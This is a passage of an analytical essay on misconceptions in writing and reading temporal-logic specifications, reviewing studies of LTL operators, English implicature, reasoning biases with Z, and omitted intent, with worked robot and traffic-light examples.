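The paper's summary of the translation task also doesn't match its table. The summary gives placing terms at the wrong moment as the most common error, but the table has only 24 of those errors across the three rounds, compared with 34 weak-until errors.

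### The operator named "after"

In round 2 the students used Electrum, a version of the modelling tool Alloy that includes LTL. Electrum uses English words for the operators, with "after" for "next", so the formula "after red" means that red is on in the next state.

One question asked for a formula for a rule about blinking. If red is on in any state, it must be off one state later and on again two states later. A student answered:

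always (red after (not red) and (not red) after red)

The student used "after" to join two events, as English speakers do. But Electrum's "after" applies only to what follows it, and a space between two terms counts as "and". The formula therefore means that, in every state, red is both on and off, and is both on and off in the next state too. No trace can satisfy this, yet Electrum accepted the formula as grammatical. Someone who read it aloud might well think it expressed the rule.

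Greenman and colleagues call this a vernacular misconception, a misunderstanding that arises because a technical term already has an everyday meaning. The student may have understood that LTL can refer to the next state, and been wrong only about how the word "after" works. So English words can cause errors of their own, even when they are used to make a notation easier to read.

For round 4 and that year's course, the researchers renamed "after" to "next_state", because Alloy reserves "next" for something else. *More Temporal-Mode Forge* (2023), part of the teaching material for the course, CSCI 1710, says the new name is wordy but the best available, since the traditional symbol X is not very descriptive. Forge's *Addendum for Alloy Users* gives the same reason for the change in Forge, the teaching tool based on Alloy: "A after B" looks as if it joins two terms. It adds that Alloy and Electrum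 still use "after", which Alloy's documentation still lists as an operator.

The maintainers of Alloy agreed to a different remedy, under which a line break would still count as "and" but a space would not, so the student's formula would now produce an error message. Greenman and colleagues believe the new name was an improvement but do not report comparing it directly with the old one. Round 4 had only 11 students and also used a locomotive in place of the lights, so the effect of the name would be hard to isolate.

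### Traces that end

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later repeated the approach with finite traces in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024), collecting more than 3,000 answers over three years. Finite-trace LTL suits tasks such as describing a program that terminates, but its operators behave differently at the end of a trace. "Next red" is false in the last state because there is no next state, while "weak next red", which uses a second operator, is true there.

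The study included two classes at a public university in Britain, researchers at a symposium on finite-trace logics in AI, and students on an embedded systems course at a private American university. The American students answered questions about ordinary LTL, first after reading a textbook and again after a lecture.

| Group | People | Judging traces | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
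| British students, 2023 | 22 | 2% wrong | 16% wrong | 21% wrong |
| British students, 2024 | 18 | 3% wrong | 16% wrong | 25% wrong |
| Symposium researchers | 24 | 8% wrong | 20% wrong | 34% wrong |
| American students, before the lecture | 31 | 27% wrong | 48% wrong | 66% wrong |
| American students, after the lecture | 24 | 20% wrong | 39% wrong | 63% wrong |

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues warn against comparing the groups, because the sets of questions differed. Within each group, though, people were best at judging traces and worst at writing formulas, as in the earlier study.

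The symposium researchers made a higher proportion of errors than the British students. However, the researchers had only 15 minutes at first, although some finished later, and 11 of the 24 said they knew finite-trace LTL specifically, whereas the students had just had a lecture on it. The result is therefore poor evidence that experts understand the logic less well than students, but it does suggest that a research career in a related area does little to prevent these errors.

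The study added six types of error to the code book.

| Question | Wrong answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Describe "red and not next blue" for traces that end | Red is on in the first state and blue is off in the second | A trace with a single red state also satisfies the formula |
| Green is on in the final state (for endless traces) | eventually always green | An endless trace has no final state |
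| Blue alternates between on and off | always (blue and next not blue) | Blue would have to be both on and off in the second state |
| Red is on exactly once | eventually (red and next always not red) | Red can come on several times before the last time |
| Blue is on in at least two states | (eventually blue) until (eventually blue) | One blue state is enough |
| Red cannot stay on for three states in a row | always not next next next red | Red can be on in the first three states, and never again after that |

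The last error comes from the belief that each "next" adds a state to the period a formula covers, when three in a row refer only to the state three steps ahead. Greenman and colleagues had suspected this misconception after round 1 of the earlier study but found almost no sign of it in later rounds. It reappeared among the American students on the embedded systems course, who were new to temporal logic, but not among the British students or the symposium researchers. Greenman and colleagues suggest that teaching may correct it easily.

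The error about "exactly once" is more persistent. People wrote the same wrong formula in the earlier study, and eight answers from the symposium contained this error. The question asked for two formulas, one for each type of trace, and people who made the mistake made it in both, so the eight answers came from four people. Each researcher received only two of the five writing questions, so about ten would have seen this one. Around four in ten of these specialists made the mistake, though the sample is tiny.

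The evidence for the alternating-light error is much weaker, because all four examples came from two people. The expanded code book is still useful for teaching, and the programming languages group at Brown University has built an online practice program, the *LTL Tutor*, around such misconceptions.

### Wrong beliefs and other causes

The trace questions are the best evidence that people hold wrong beliefs about the operators, because they involve no translation. In round 2, about half the students gave the answer that would be correct if "until" meant weak until. Guessing would also produce about half on a yes-or-no question, but the students clearly weren't guessing throughout, since 95% of them correctly answered a question about "next" and they explained their answers in writing. A year later, most of a different group made the same error on a question about a locomotive while thinking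 aloud. Carelessness cannot easily explain these results.

Wrong beliefs about the operators explain the writing errors less well. The researchers in round 3 misjudged about 3% of traces but got 28% of their formulas wrong. The British students misjudged 2% or 3% of traces and got over a fifth of their formulas wrong. It is easier to answer a trace question correctly despite a wrong belief, since a guess has an even chance of being right and a single trace can reveal only certain beliefs. Even so, people who apply the operators correctly to almost every trace probably have some other difficulty when they write formulas.

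The missing "always" is the most important uncertain case because it is so common. Someone who omits it might believe that a formula without a temporal operator applies in every state, which would be a misconception about the logic. Or they might know the rule and leave the word out, as people do in English when they say "if the alarm is on, stay outside". The trace questions could not easily separate these explanations. The question about the plain formula "red" used a trace in which red is off at first and on afterwards. That trace violates both "red" and "always red", so a student who confused the two could still answer correctly. *Data for Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* (2025) reanalyses the wrong formulas from rounds 3 and 4 for possible influences of everyday language.

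Correct answers can also hide misconceptions. A student who thinks that until does not guarantee its second condition may write "(x until y) and eventually y", which is correct even though the second part is unnecessary. Greenman and colleagues found some answers that seemed to hide misconceptions this way, although they did not search systematically. This may be one reason why the weak until error appears 26 times among the round 2 translations into English and only twice among the formulas. The error rates for writing could therefore understate how many people hold the belief, even though many of the errors have other causes.

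The labels involve judgement. The high kappa shows that two coders applied the rules in the same way, but not that they identified what the participants were thinking. The same wrong formula can come from different misconceptions, and only the 11 students in round 4 explained their reasoning aloud. Round 2 also displayed traces as rows of letters in brackets, and 13 responses showed confusion about this format.

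Error rates depend heavily on who takes part. The students in the first study all took the same course with the same instructor. When the 2023 British students answered the original LTL questions as homework after a lecture, 92% of their answers were correct, compared with about 76% in round 2, as calculated from the error rates above. Differences in teaching, preparation and working conditions could all have contributed. But the same kinds of error recur in several groups, with both English and single-letter operator names, so the list of misconceptions is more reliable than any estimate of how common each one is.

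It is also unclear how the results apply to real specifications. The sentences were short, the lights had no purpose to make one reading more sensible than another, and participants had no program to show them example traces. Greenman and colleagues accept that such a program might have reduced the errors. They also expect longer formulas to cause difficulties that their simple ones did not.

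## The view that everyday English misleads

Some of the researchers and students in these experiments judged almost every trace correctly but still got a fifth or more of their formulas wrong. They seem to know what the operators mean, so the errors may start with the English. English speakers leave out a lot of information about time because their listeners can infer it. Software doesn't fill in these gaps, so leaving the same information out of a formula produces a different rule. A reader can make the opposite mistake by reading into a formula or its translation what an English speaker would have meant by the same words.

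### What listeners add to a sentence

Suppose someone asks a programmer, "Did you get the code working?" and the programmer answers, "I've spent the last week debugging." The answer doesn't literally address the question, but most people would conclude that the code still doesn't work. Gordon (2024), in *The Linguistics of Programming*, uses this exchange to introduce implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for meaning that a listener adds to what a sentence states. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025) summarises his account: listeners assume that a speaker is trying to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and they add whatever the sentence needs to fit that assumption.

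Linguists test for an implicature by trying to cancel it. "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset" suggests that the speaker mounted first. But a speaker can say "I got on my horse, and earlier I rode into the sunset" without contradiction, so the order is inferred by the listener and is not part of the meaning of "and".

People read a time order into conditionals in much the same way. "If you press the button, the lift comes" suggests that the lift comes afterwards. In a story, each event is normally understood to happen after the one before it, which linguists call narrative time. "She wrote the report, checked the figures and went home" describes three steps in order, unless the speaker adds "but not in that order".

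Many sentences can also describe either one occasion or a repeated pattern. Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, gives the example "The door will open when you approach", which could describe how an automatic door works or what will happen on one particular visit. Linguists call the first reading habitual. Listeners have to use context to tell which reading is meant.

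LTL has none of these conventions. Both sides of "and" or "implies" apply to the same state, and mentioning an event does not move the formula forward to when the event happens. In *Mocking Temporal Logic* (2024), a paper on teaching temporal rules through software testing, Gordon points out that LTL needs an explicit operator for every shift in time.

### Gordon's reanalysis of the mistakes

Gordon examined the wrong formulas people wrote in rounds 3 and 4 of *Little Tricky Logic*. He chose these rounds because the researchers had by then reworded sentences that confused earlier participants. He compared each wrong formula with the sentence and the correct formula, and asked whether a different implicature, or a choice between one occasion and every occasion, could have produced it. He linked 12 of the 15 researcher mistakes and 12 of the 25 student mistakes to at least one of four phenomena.

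| Phenomenon | Typical mistake | Labels, researchers | Labels, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| One occasion or every occasion | No "always" in front of the formula | 8 | 10 |
| "And" meaning "and then" | No "next" after "and" | 3 | 0 |
| "If" meaning "if, then later" | No "next" after "implies" | 0 | 2 |
| Narrative time | Treating an event as the new starting point | 2 | 0 |

These counts add up the figures that Gordon gives for each sentence. Some answers received more than one label.

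One of the researchers, answering the question about a red light that is on in exactly one state, wrote:

(not red) until (red and always not red)

The correct formula is:

(not red) until (red and next always not red)

The wrong formula requires red to be on and off in the same state, so no trace can satisfy it. Someone who described it as "red comes on and then stays off" would be describing the right behaviour instead. The writer may have expected the right side of "and" to start one state later, as it often does in English.

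A more complicated mistake involves the rule about blinking. The English sentence required a red light to go off "in the next state" whenever it was on, and to come back on one state later. Another answer from a researcher was:

(eventually red) implies next (not red and next red)

The correct formula is:

always (red implies (next not red and next next red))

In a story, "the next state" would mean the one after red comes on. In the participant's formula, "next" counts from the first state of the trace, so if red ever comes on, it must be off in the second state and on in the third. A light that is off in the first state and then alternates on, off, on, off fits the sentence but violates the formula, because it is on in the second state. A light that is off for two states and then stays on forever satisfies the formula but does not fit the sentence. The formula also lacks an "always", so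 even if "next" counted from the first red state, the rule would cover only that occasion.

In *The Linguistics of Programming*, Gordon distinguishes two ways such mistakes can arise. The writer may not realise that an implicature of the sentence has to go into the formula, or may expect the logic to add an implicature. He suggests that teaching can contribute to the omissions, because logic courses train students not to infer anything that a text does not state. That training helps people read formulas but can mislead them when they translate a sentence such as "If the train is arriving its warning lights are on." Most English speakers take this as a general rule, although nothing in the sentence marks it as one.

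### How translation brings the ambiguity back

Languages differ in what speakers must specify. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing against replacing formal languages with natural ones, gives the example of grammatical gender, which some languages require and others lack. Someone translating into a language that requires gender has to decide something the original left open, and so does someone translating English into logic. Translating the formula back into English can lose that decision.

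Suppose an engineer wants the robot to stay out of the corridor during every alarm, but forgets the "always" and writes "alarm on implies not corridor". This formula constrains only the first state. A natural translation back into English is "If the alarm is on, the robot stays out of the corridor." Most readers will take that as a rule about every alarm and approve the formula. The robot may then enter the corridor during any alarm that starts later. A missing "always" was a common writing error in *Little Tricky Logic*, and it is unusually hard to notice in ordinary English.

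The original corridor sentence is also ambiguous. "The robot stays out of the corridor until the alarm is off" could refer to the alarm ringing now or to every alarm. The formula "(not corridor) until alarm_off" expresses only the first meaning, because it stops constraining the robot the first time the alarm is off. If a translator turns the formula back into the same sentence, an operator who meant every alarm will read it that way again and approve the wrong formula, despite understanding the English.

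The word "and" can make a formula seem to specify an order when it doesn't. The formula "eventually red and eventually green" allows either light to come on first, but its English version, "the red light eventually comes on and the green light eventually comes on", suggests that red comes on first.

| Trace | eventually red and eventually green | Red comes on, and then green |
|---|---|---|
| red, green, dark | satisfies | satisfies |
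| green, red, dark | satisfies | violates |
| red and green, dark, dark | satisfies | violates |

To require a green state after a red one, the writer needs "eventually (red and next eventually green)". If the formula only requires a hospital robot to eventually collect a medicine and eventually visit a ward, the robot could visit the ward first with nothing to deliver, and a nurse who read the English version would probably not think of that.

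A translator could prevent some of these misreadings by cancelling the implicatures that the formula doesn't support. The translation of the lights formula could end with "in either order", and the translation of the until formula could add "this covers only the time before the alarm first falls silent". But longer translations are harder to read, and the translator has to predict what each reader will infer beyond the literal meaning.

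Gordon expects people who review machine-written formulas to have the same difficulties as people who write their own. That seems reasonable, but he analysed only the writing of formulas. Neither his study nor the original experiment measured how often an English translation led someone to approve a wrong formula for these reasons.

### How practitioners read requirements

People who work with requirements disagree about what simple conditionals mean. For *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (2021), Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues surveyed 104 people who write, check or implement software requirements. Each person read 12 sentences. Four came from a Mercedes-Benz document about an automatic car door and four from NASA and European Space Agency documents. The other four were the car-door sentences with the events replaced by abstract ones, such as "event A".

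For each sentence, participants said what happens if the condition does not occur. In 51% of the 1,248 answers, they said the sentence leaves this open, which is how logic treats "implies". In 46.9%, they said the consequence would not occur. In the remaining 2.1%, they said it would occur anyway, which the researchers took as a sign of careless reading.

This disagreement affects even simple rules. Fischbach and colleagues give the example of a system that must show an error message if it detects an error. The formula "always (error implies message)" allows the system to show the message when there is no error. Someone who reads "if" as "only if" would think the formula rules out false alarms, and an English translation containing "if" wouldn't correct that mistake.

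Participants also said when the consequence occurs. They chose some indefinite later point in 37.1% of answers, the same time as the condition in 29.8% and immediately afterwards in 20.1%. They said the order in time was irrelevant in only 13%. They mostly agreed that "while" means at the same time, but disagreed about "if" and "when". For one sentence with "when", 34 people chose the same time, 43 chose immediately afterwards and 19 chose some later point.

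The best evidence that readers add information comes from comparing the car-door sentences with their abstract copies. Participants chose "some indefinite later point" in 47.1% of answers about the abstract sentences, but in only about 18% of answers about the car-door sentences (calculated from the published percentages). The wording was the same, so knowledge of how car doors behave probably made the difference. Even with that knowledge, participants split almost evenly on whether the consequence could occur without the condition.

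The survey shows how people interpret English, not whether those interpretations lead to wrong formulas. Its questions were directly about time, which may have encouraged people to find a time order they would not otherwise have considered. About 94% of participants were not native English speakers, and most worked in Germany. Fischbach and colleagues say this is normal for projects with requirements written in English, but also call for a study of native speakers.

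Their own formula for "only if" contains a mistake like those Gordon describes. To express that G does not occur unless F does, they add "always (not F implies not eventually G)". In English, "if F does not occur" can refer to a whole run. The formula checks each state separately, so one state without F forbids G from then on. A system that starts without an error, then has one and then shows the message violates the formula. The survey results don't depend on this formula, because participants answered in plain English and never saw it.

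### Requirements with several STL readings

Grammar can also make a sentence ambiguous without any implicature. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, use the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The robot may have to avoid A whichever destination it chooses, or only if it goes to C. The corresponding formulas are:

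eventually[0,10] (B or C) and always[0,10] not A

eventually[0,10] B or (eventually[0,10] C and always[0,10] not A)

A robot that crosses A and reaches B after eight seconds violates the first formula but satisfies the second. A translator could turn both formulas back into the original instruction, so the person who gave it could not tell which formula the robot will follow. Brackets or indentation, as in the version that Siu and colleagues tested, would show the difference, but they would not help when "and" means "and then", because the grouping is already clear there.

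Fushimi and colleagues built a program that returns a formula for each grammatical reading of a sentence. They tried it on 12 sentences. For five of them, it returned two to five formulas, which matched the readings they had identified themselves. They chose the sentences to demonstrate the method, so five in 12 is not an estimate of how often real instructions are ambiguous. They did not test which readings people notice.

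In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked three computer science students with basic training in STL to sort ambiguous requirements from unambiguous ones. One of the paper's ambiguous examples requires a signal to stay below 0.5 "within the next 30 seconds" if another signal exceeds 0.2. The 30 seconds could start immediately or when the other signal crosses the threshold. The students were 72% accurate and missed a little over a quarter of the ambiguous requirements. Three students are too few for a reliable estimate, and a language model wrote the ambiguous sentences. But unlike most reviewers approving a translation, the students knew they were looking for ambiguity.

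A worked example in the same paper shows that clarifying the English may not be enough. The user explains that a 30-second limit starts when signal x1 first exceeds 0.2, at some time between 10 and 150 seconds. The system then produces the formula

eventually[10,150] (x1 > 0.2) implies always[0,30] (x2 < 0.5)

Here, "always[0,30]" counts from the start of the run. If x1 first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the user wants to limit x2 from 100 to 130 seconds, but the formula limits it from 0 to 30. This is the same mistake as in the formula about the blinking light, but a language model wrote this one. Fang and colleagues present the formula as the correct final result.

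### How well the explanation fits the mistakes

The count of 12 of 15 in Gordon's reanalysis is weaker evidence than it appears. He rechecked his labels several weeks later, but nobody else labeled the mistakes independently, so there is no measure of agreement between coders. He also developed the categories while reading the mistakes. This is a sensible way to find a hypothesis, but it cannot test one, because he could choose categories that fit the data. Having a second coder apply fixed categories to new mistakes would be a better test.

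The published table is also inconsistent for one sentence, where it links four of the researchers' mistakes to the phenomena but reports only two labels. Gordon discarded any category that fitted just one answer, so he may have removed two labels without changing the total. If only answers with one of the four labels count, the figure for researchers would be at most 10 of 15. His data are public, so someone could check this.

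Most of the labels concern the distinction between one occasion and every occasion. Gordon applied this category to every mistake that Greenman and colleagues had attributed to a missing "always", plus one more, so the reanalysis offers a new explanation for these mistakes but no new evidence about their cause. Gordon accepts that some of them may be slips, but argues that chance is unlikely to explain them all, because they are among the most common mistakes and often occur together. This pattern counts against random slips, but a wrong belief about the logic would also produce common, repeated mistakes.

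If people leave out "always" because the English could refer to one occasion, they should make the mistake less often when the sentence starts with "whenever". Two of the five sentences did, and they averaged 3.5 of these labels each, compared with 3.7 for the other three. The numbers are tiny and the sentences differ in other ways, but the explicit word made no visible difference. The participants probably understood that the rule applied every time but didn't see that the formula had to state it. Gordon's account allows for this, but that makes it hard to distinguish from the explanation that people misunderstand what a formula covers.

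Gordon's teaching experience gives mixed support. For seven years, he has taught about 70 students a year to write tests with Mockito, a Java tool in which later instructions in a chain usually describe later events, much as in a story. He reports that most of the mistakes people make in LTL are difficult or impossible to make in Mockito. But his students still often specify that something happens one step too early or too late. This is their most common conceptual mistake, and a notation closer to English evidently does not prevent it. The notation's effect on the other mistakes is unclear, because Mockito also cannot express many LTL rules and Gordon had no comparison group.

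Nobody recorded the native languages of the people who wrote the formulas. Gordon notes that implicatures are among the hardest parts of a second language to learn, and that they sometimes differ between varieties of English. Some participants may therefore have misread the sentences for reasons that would not apply to native speakers.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A new experiment could give the same people three tasks and compare how often they treat "always" correctly in each. People who leave it out because the English sentence misleads them should produce different results from people who believe that a formula without "always" already applies in every state.

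| Task | If the sentence misleads them | If they have a wrong belief about the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Write a formula from examples of allowed and forbidden traces, with no sentence | Fewer missing "always" | No improvement |
| Write a formula from a sentence that adds "on every occasion" | Fewer missing "always" | No improvement |
| Judge whether the trace dark, red, dark satisfies "red implies next red" | Mostly correct | Mostly wrong |

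The trace in the last task satisfies the formula because red is off in the first state. Slips would appear in all three tasks, and participants should be able to correct many of them when asked to check their answers. The task without a sentence would not remove English completely, because people might describe the traces to themselves before writing the formula.

People may also believe that the logic works like English because English is the language they know. They would then give the answers in the last column even though the belief came from English. Researchers could test this by repeating the tasks with native speakers of a language whose grammar marks repeated events. If the belief comes from English usage, those speakers should leave out "always" less often.

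## The view that people reason badly about what a rule permits

In *Formal methods: no cure for faulty reasoning*, Loomes and Vinter (1996) argue that people reason badly even about rules whose every word they understand. If they are right, teaching people what the operators mean and rewording misleading English translations will not be enough. Psychologists had already shown that people make systematic mistakes when they reason from sentences containing words such as "if", "or" and "all". Loomes and Vinter suggest that people make similar mistakes when mathematical symbols replace the words. In their preliminary experiments, people often relied on rules of thumb about what was likely instead of logic.

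The main evidence comes from experiments with Z, a language based on logic and set theory that is used to specify the state of a system and the operations that change it. The rules in these experiments contained no "until" or "eventually", so misunderstood temporal operators cannot explain the errors people made.

### Experiments with trained users of Z

In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot describe four experiments with a total of 120 people who knew Z: 72 academic staff, 26 students and 22 software professionals. On average they had used Z for 4.6 years, and 110 had studied formal logic. They worked without supervision or time pressure. Each task consisted of a short description, a few lines of Z and four possible conclusions, one of which was that nothing followed.

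Forty people took part in the experiment on conditional rules. Half reasoned about colours and shapes, and the other half about realistic systems such as a library database or a missile guidance program. The 16 tasks covered four kinds of inference, with and without negation. The table applies each kind to the rule "if the alarm is on, the robot is outside the corridor".

| Inference | What the reader learns | Conclusion | Does it follow? | Correct answers |
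|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The alarm is on | The robot is outside | Yes | 98% |
| Modus tollens | The robot is in the corridor | The alarm is off | Yes | 83% |
| Denying the antecedent | The alarm is off | The robot is in the corridor | No | 85% |
| Affirming the consequent | The robot is outside | The alarm is on | No | 73% |

The paper's ranking swaps the last two percentages, almost certainly by mistake. Vinter and colleagues write that participants had most difficulty with affirming the consequent, where up to 45% drew the false conclusion, compared with up to 30% for denying the antecedent. Their regression also puts the four inferences in the order shown here.

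Some of these errors could come from everyday English. Someone who reads "if" as "if and only if" will draw both false conclusions, and about half the practitioners Fischbach and colleagues surveyed read conditionals that way. But modus tollens is valid on either reading, and participants still got 17% of those tasks wrong. They knew the rule and had all the time they wanted, so faulty reasoning is the more likely cause.

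The average score was about 85%, which is far from showing that trained people cannot reason about specifications. However, the tasks were far easier than a real review, since each involved one short rule and a direct question with the right answer among the options. Participants also tended to make the same errors. In a pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues point out that a team can overlook shared errors even when its members check each other's work.

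### Matching bias and real-world content

One of the biases in the Z experiment was already known from the selection task, a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other". Checking the rule requires turning over the A and the 7, because an A behind the 7 would break it. Many people choose the A and the 4, although nothing behind the 4 could break the rule.

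People may choose these cards to look for evidence that the rule is true, or simply because the rule mentions them, a tendency psychologists call matching bias. Psychologists can separate the two explanations by changing the rule to "if there is an A, there is not a 4". The 4 could now break the rule, so people who choose the cards it mentions get the right answer. In *The role of content in reasoning*, Manktelow reviews such studies and concludes that matching is a main influence on abstract versions of the task, and that realistic subject matter often improves people's logic.

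Vinter and colleagues saw signs of matching bias in the group that reasoned about colours and shapes, on the two inferences where nothing follows. This group was right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the group that reasoned about realistic systems. In one abstract task, the rule was that if a shape is a circle, its new colour is not blue. Participants learned that the new colour was not blue and had to say what followed about the shape. In the realistic version, the rule was that a nuclear reactor does not report "OK" if its cooling temperature is above the maximum, and participants learned that it had not reported "OK". Nothing follows in either case, but this may be easier to see with the reactor, because people can easily think of other faults that would stop it from reporting "OK".

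Real-world knowledge can also mislead. The group with realistic systems showed signs of belief bias, a tendency to accept a conclusion because it is believable. In the other Z experiments, the abstract group did better on many tasks. Vinter (1998) reports in *Evaluating formal specifications*, a thesis on the whole series, that reasoning depended on subject matter, negation and experience. A reader who knows that a robot playing capture the flag is supposed to bring the flag home may assume that a specification requires this, even when it only requires the robot to reach the flag.

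The effect of formal notation also varied with the kind of statement. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot (1997), in *Quantified reasoning in formal specification*, found that many everyday errors with "all" and "some" persisted in Z. In English, people make some of these errors because they take "some" to mean "some but not all", whereas logicians allow it to include all. In *« At least one » problem with « some » formal reasoning paradigms*, people gave significantly more logical answers when researchers spelled out the logical meaning. That explanation is less convincing for Z because its symbol has only the logical meaning and the participants had learned it, although they may still have said "some" to themselves.

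Few of the everyday errors with "and" and "or", however, carried over to the formal notation. *A study of disjunctive and conjunctive reasoning in formal logic* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1997) concluded that the notation had helped, although people still made mistakes. So the claim that notation makes no difference is too strong, even on the evidence of the researchers most closely associated with it.

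### Rewriting a rule

Loomes and Vinter think that specification writers can reduce errors by replacing some expressions with equivalent ones. Vinter and colleagues illustrate this with a missile system that reports either "Hit" or "Miss". One rule is "if the current position is not the target, the report is Miss". Someone who learns that the report is "Hit" has to reason backwards, by modus tollens, to conclude that the position is the target. The equivalent rule "if the report is Hit, the current position is the target" gives that conclusion directly.

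They used a statistical model of the conditional experiment to estimate the benefit. For an expert, the predicted chance of error falls from 4.4% to 0.5%. For a novice it falls from about 21% to 2.9%, where the first figure is calculated from their published coefficients. (Their own comparison for the novice starts from a version with single letters as names, so it combines the effect of rewriting with that of realistic names.)

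These are predictions from a model that is not very good. It classified 87.8% of answers correctly, but simply predicting that every answer would be correct would have been right about 85% of the time.

Rewriting also makes some questions harder to answer. If the reader instead learns that the current position is not the target, they can apply the original rule directly but need modus tollens to apply the new one. An author who knows which question readers will ask can choose the better form. A reviewer looking for unexpected consequences has to reason in both directions, and neither form makes both easy.

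### Looking for one good case

Validating a specification requires harder reasoning than any of these tasks. A specification is safe to approve only if its author would accept every trace it permits. A reviewer who thinks of one permitted trace that the author would accept has not shown that the others are acceptable.

People who stop after thinking of one good behaviour that a specification permits would approve most specifications, because even bad ones usually permit something good. This would explain the affirmation bias in capture the flag, although a follow-up study didn't find that bias.

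In the corridor example, an operator who reads "(not corridor) until alarm_off" probably pictures the robot waiting while the alarm rings, then going in once it stops. The formula permits this, so the operator is satisfied. But many alarms pulse, and *alarm_off* is also true in the gaps between beeps. The table compares the formula with the standing rule, again listing the alarm first and the robot second.

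| Trace | (not corridor) until alarm_off | always (alarm on implies not corridor) | Would the operator accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| on/out, on/out, off/in | satisfies | satisfies | Yes |
| on/out, off/out, on/in, off/in | satisfies | violates | No |
| on/out, off/in, on/out, off/out | satisfies | satisfies | Probably not |

The second trace repeats the earlier problem of the alarm ringing again, except that the second alarm is now just the next beep. The standing rule forbids this trace but permits the third, in which a fast robot enters and leaves the corridor between beeps. Someone who compared the two formulas and chose the better one could therefore still approve a rule that permits a bad case.

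Bad traces are not hard to find here, so the number of possible traces is a poor explanation for such oversights. If each trace stays in the same state from the fifth position onward, there are 1,024 possible traces, and the until formula permits 682 of them. In 440 of these, the robot is in the corridor at some point while the alarm is ringing. An operator who drew three permitted traces at random would have a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. Many random traces have alarms that switch on and off erratically, so a realistic sample would contain fewer bad cases. Even so, an operator who misses the problem has probably considered only the situation that the rule was written for.

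Software testers seem to have a similar habit. Calikli, Arslan and Bener (2010) write in *Confirmation Bias in Software Development and Testing* that testers should try to make a program fail, but that testers and developers are more likely to choose tests they expect it to pass. They start from this claim and study who is most prone to the habit. Their study concerns programs, so it gives only indirect support to an account of how people read specifications.

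Matching bias could produce the same oversights without any preference for good traces. The until formula mentions the alarm falling silent but not the alarm starting again, so a reader who considers only what the formula mentions won't think of a second beep. In the Wason task, choices that looked like a search for confirmation often turned out to be matching. Researchers could test this explanation by giving readers an equivalent formula that explicitly mentions the bad case. Readers who match would then notice the problem more often, while those who stop at the first good trace would still miss it.

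Siu and colleagues reanalysed the trace answers from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that mismatches also seemed harder to detect than matches. This doesn't specifically support the one-good-case account, because these people were shown a single trace and did not need to imagine others. They may have checked the states that fitted the formula and overlooked the one that didn't.

A simpler explanation is that people misunderstand the operators. Those who treat "until" as the weak until accept traces that violate the formula. The reanalysis did not separate out this common misconception, so it is poor evidence for a general bias in reasoning.

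### Students who did well with Z

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, conclude that the findings of Vinter and colleagues "do not necessarily hold". They tested 25 computing students at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria, about two months into an optional specification course. In the comprehension part of the study, students read a small Z specification with some input data and chose the result from a list.

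| What the questions tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols and functions | 89% |
| Implications, overall | 79% |
| A single implication | 83% |
| The same rule written with "not" and "or" | 82.5% |
| An implication inside another implication | 66% |
| Operations with incomplete descriptions | 63% |

Siu and colleagues object that these were all students of the subject, and that they scored highest only at recognising symbols. The objection about symbols is a little unfair, because the students had to work out a result from the data, which takes more than recognition. The objection that they were all students of the subject is stronger. They had far less experience of Z than Vinter's participants, but they had chosen the course and were still practising its material, and their test scores correlated strongly with their course results (0.69). The study shows that people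 can learn to read short specifications fairly quickly, but it doesn't show how well they would do a few years later, or how people who hadn't taken the course would do.

The two groups of researchers disagree more in their conclusions than in their results. Vinter's participants got about 85% of the conditional tasks right, and Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students got 83% of the questions on single implications right, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the questions were different. Vinter and colleagues describe their results as showing large numbers of errors, while Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer describe theirs as evidence that people widely understand implications.

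Which description fits better depends on how many rules a reader has to get right. Someone with an 83% chance of understanding each rule would understand all ten rules in a set only about 16% of the time, if the errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster in particular people and rules, which would raise that figure, but 83% can still be too low for approving a specification, even though it would be a respectable exam score.

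The lowest score in the Klagenfurt study came from the questions closest to validation. In most programming languages, a variable that an instruction doesn't mention keeps its value, but in Z, an operation that can change the state allows any variable it doesn't mention to take any value. So the colour-and-shape task in Vinter's experiment included a separate line stating that the shape stays the same. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think their students read the specifications as programs. A student who does that believes the specification rules out changes that it permits.

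Their remedy is to describe what an operation does in every situation. They report that this made specifications much easier to understand, but they give no separate figures for the improvement. An author could do the same for the corridor formula by adding "after that, the robot may enter the corridor even if the alarm rings again". The operator would then only have to decide whether the robot should be allowed in, without first having to think of the second alarm.

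## The view that the intent was never fully stated

Telling the operator that the robot may enter during a second alarm helps only if the operator knows whether that is acceptable, and the operator may never have thought about it. Even if a formula matches its sentence exactly, and a reader understands both and works out everything they permit, the formula can still be wrong because the sentence left out part of what its author wanted.

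The best argument for this view is that a condition the author leaves out of the original sentence will also be missing from the formula and from any accurate translation of the formula. All three will match, so comparing them won't reveal the omission. Neither training in logic nor clearer English would help. Ye and Yin make the same point about language models, that no translator, however capable, can recover information nobody wrote down.

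### What people leave out

| What is missing | Example | Does the formula look complete? |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold or trigger | "The robot slows down near people" gives no speed and no distance | No, someone has to supply the numbers |
| A condition too obvious to state | The robot must not silence the alarm itself | Yes |
| An assurance that the situation the rule governs can arise | The system grants every request, but no request can reach it | Yes |
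| A wish that the author discovers only on seeing the result | The robot waits outside the corridor and blocks the doorway | Yes |

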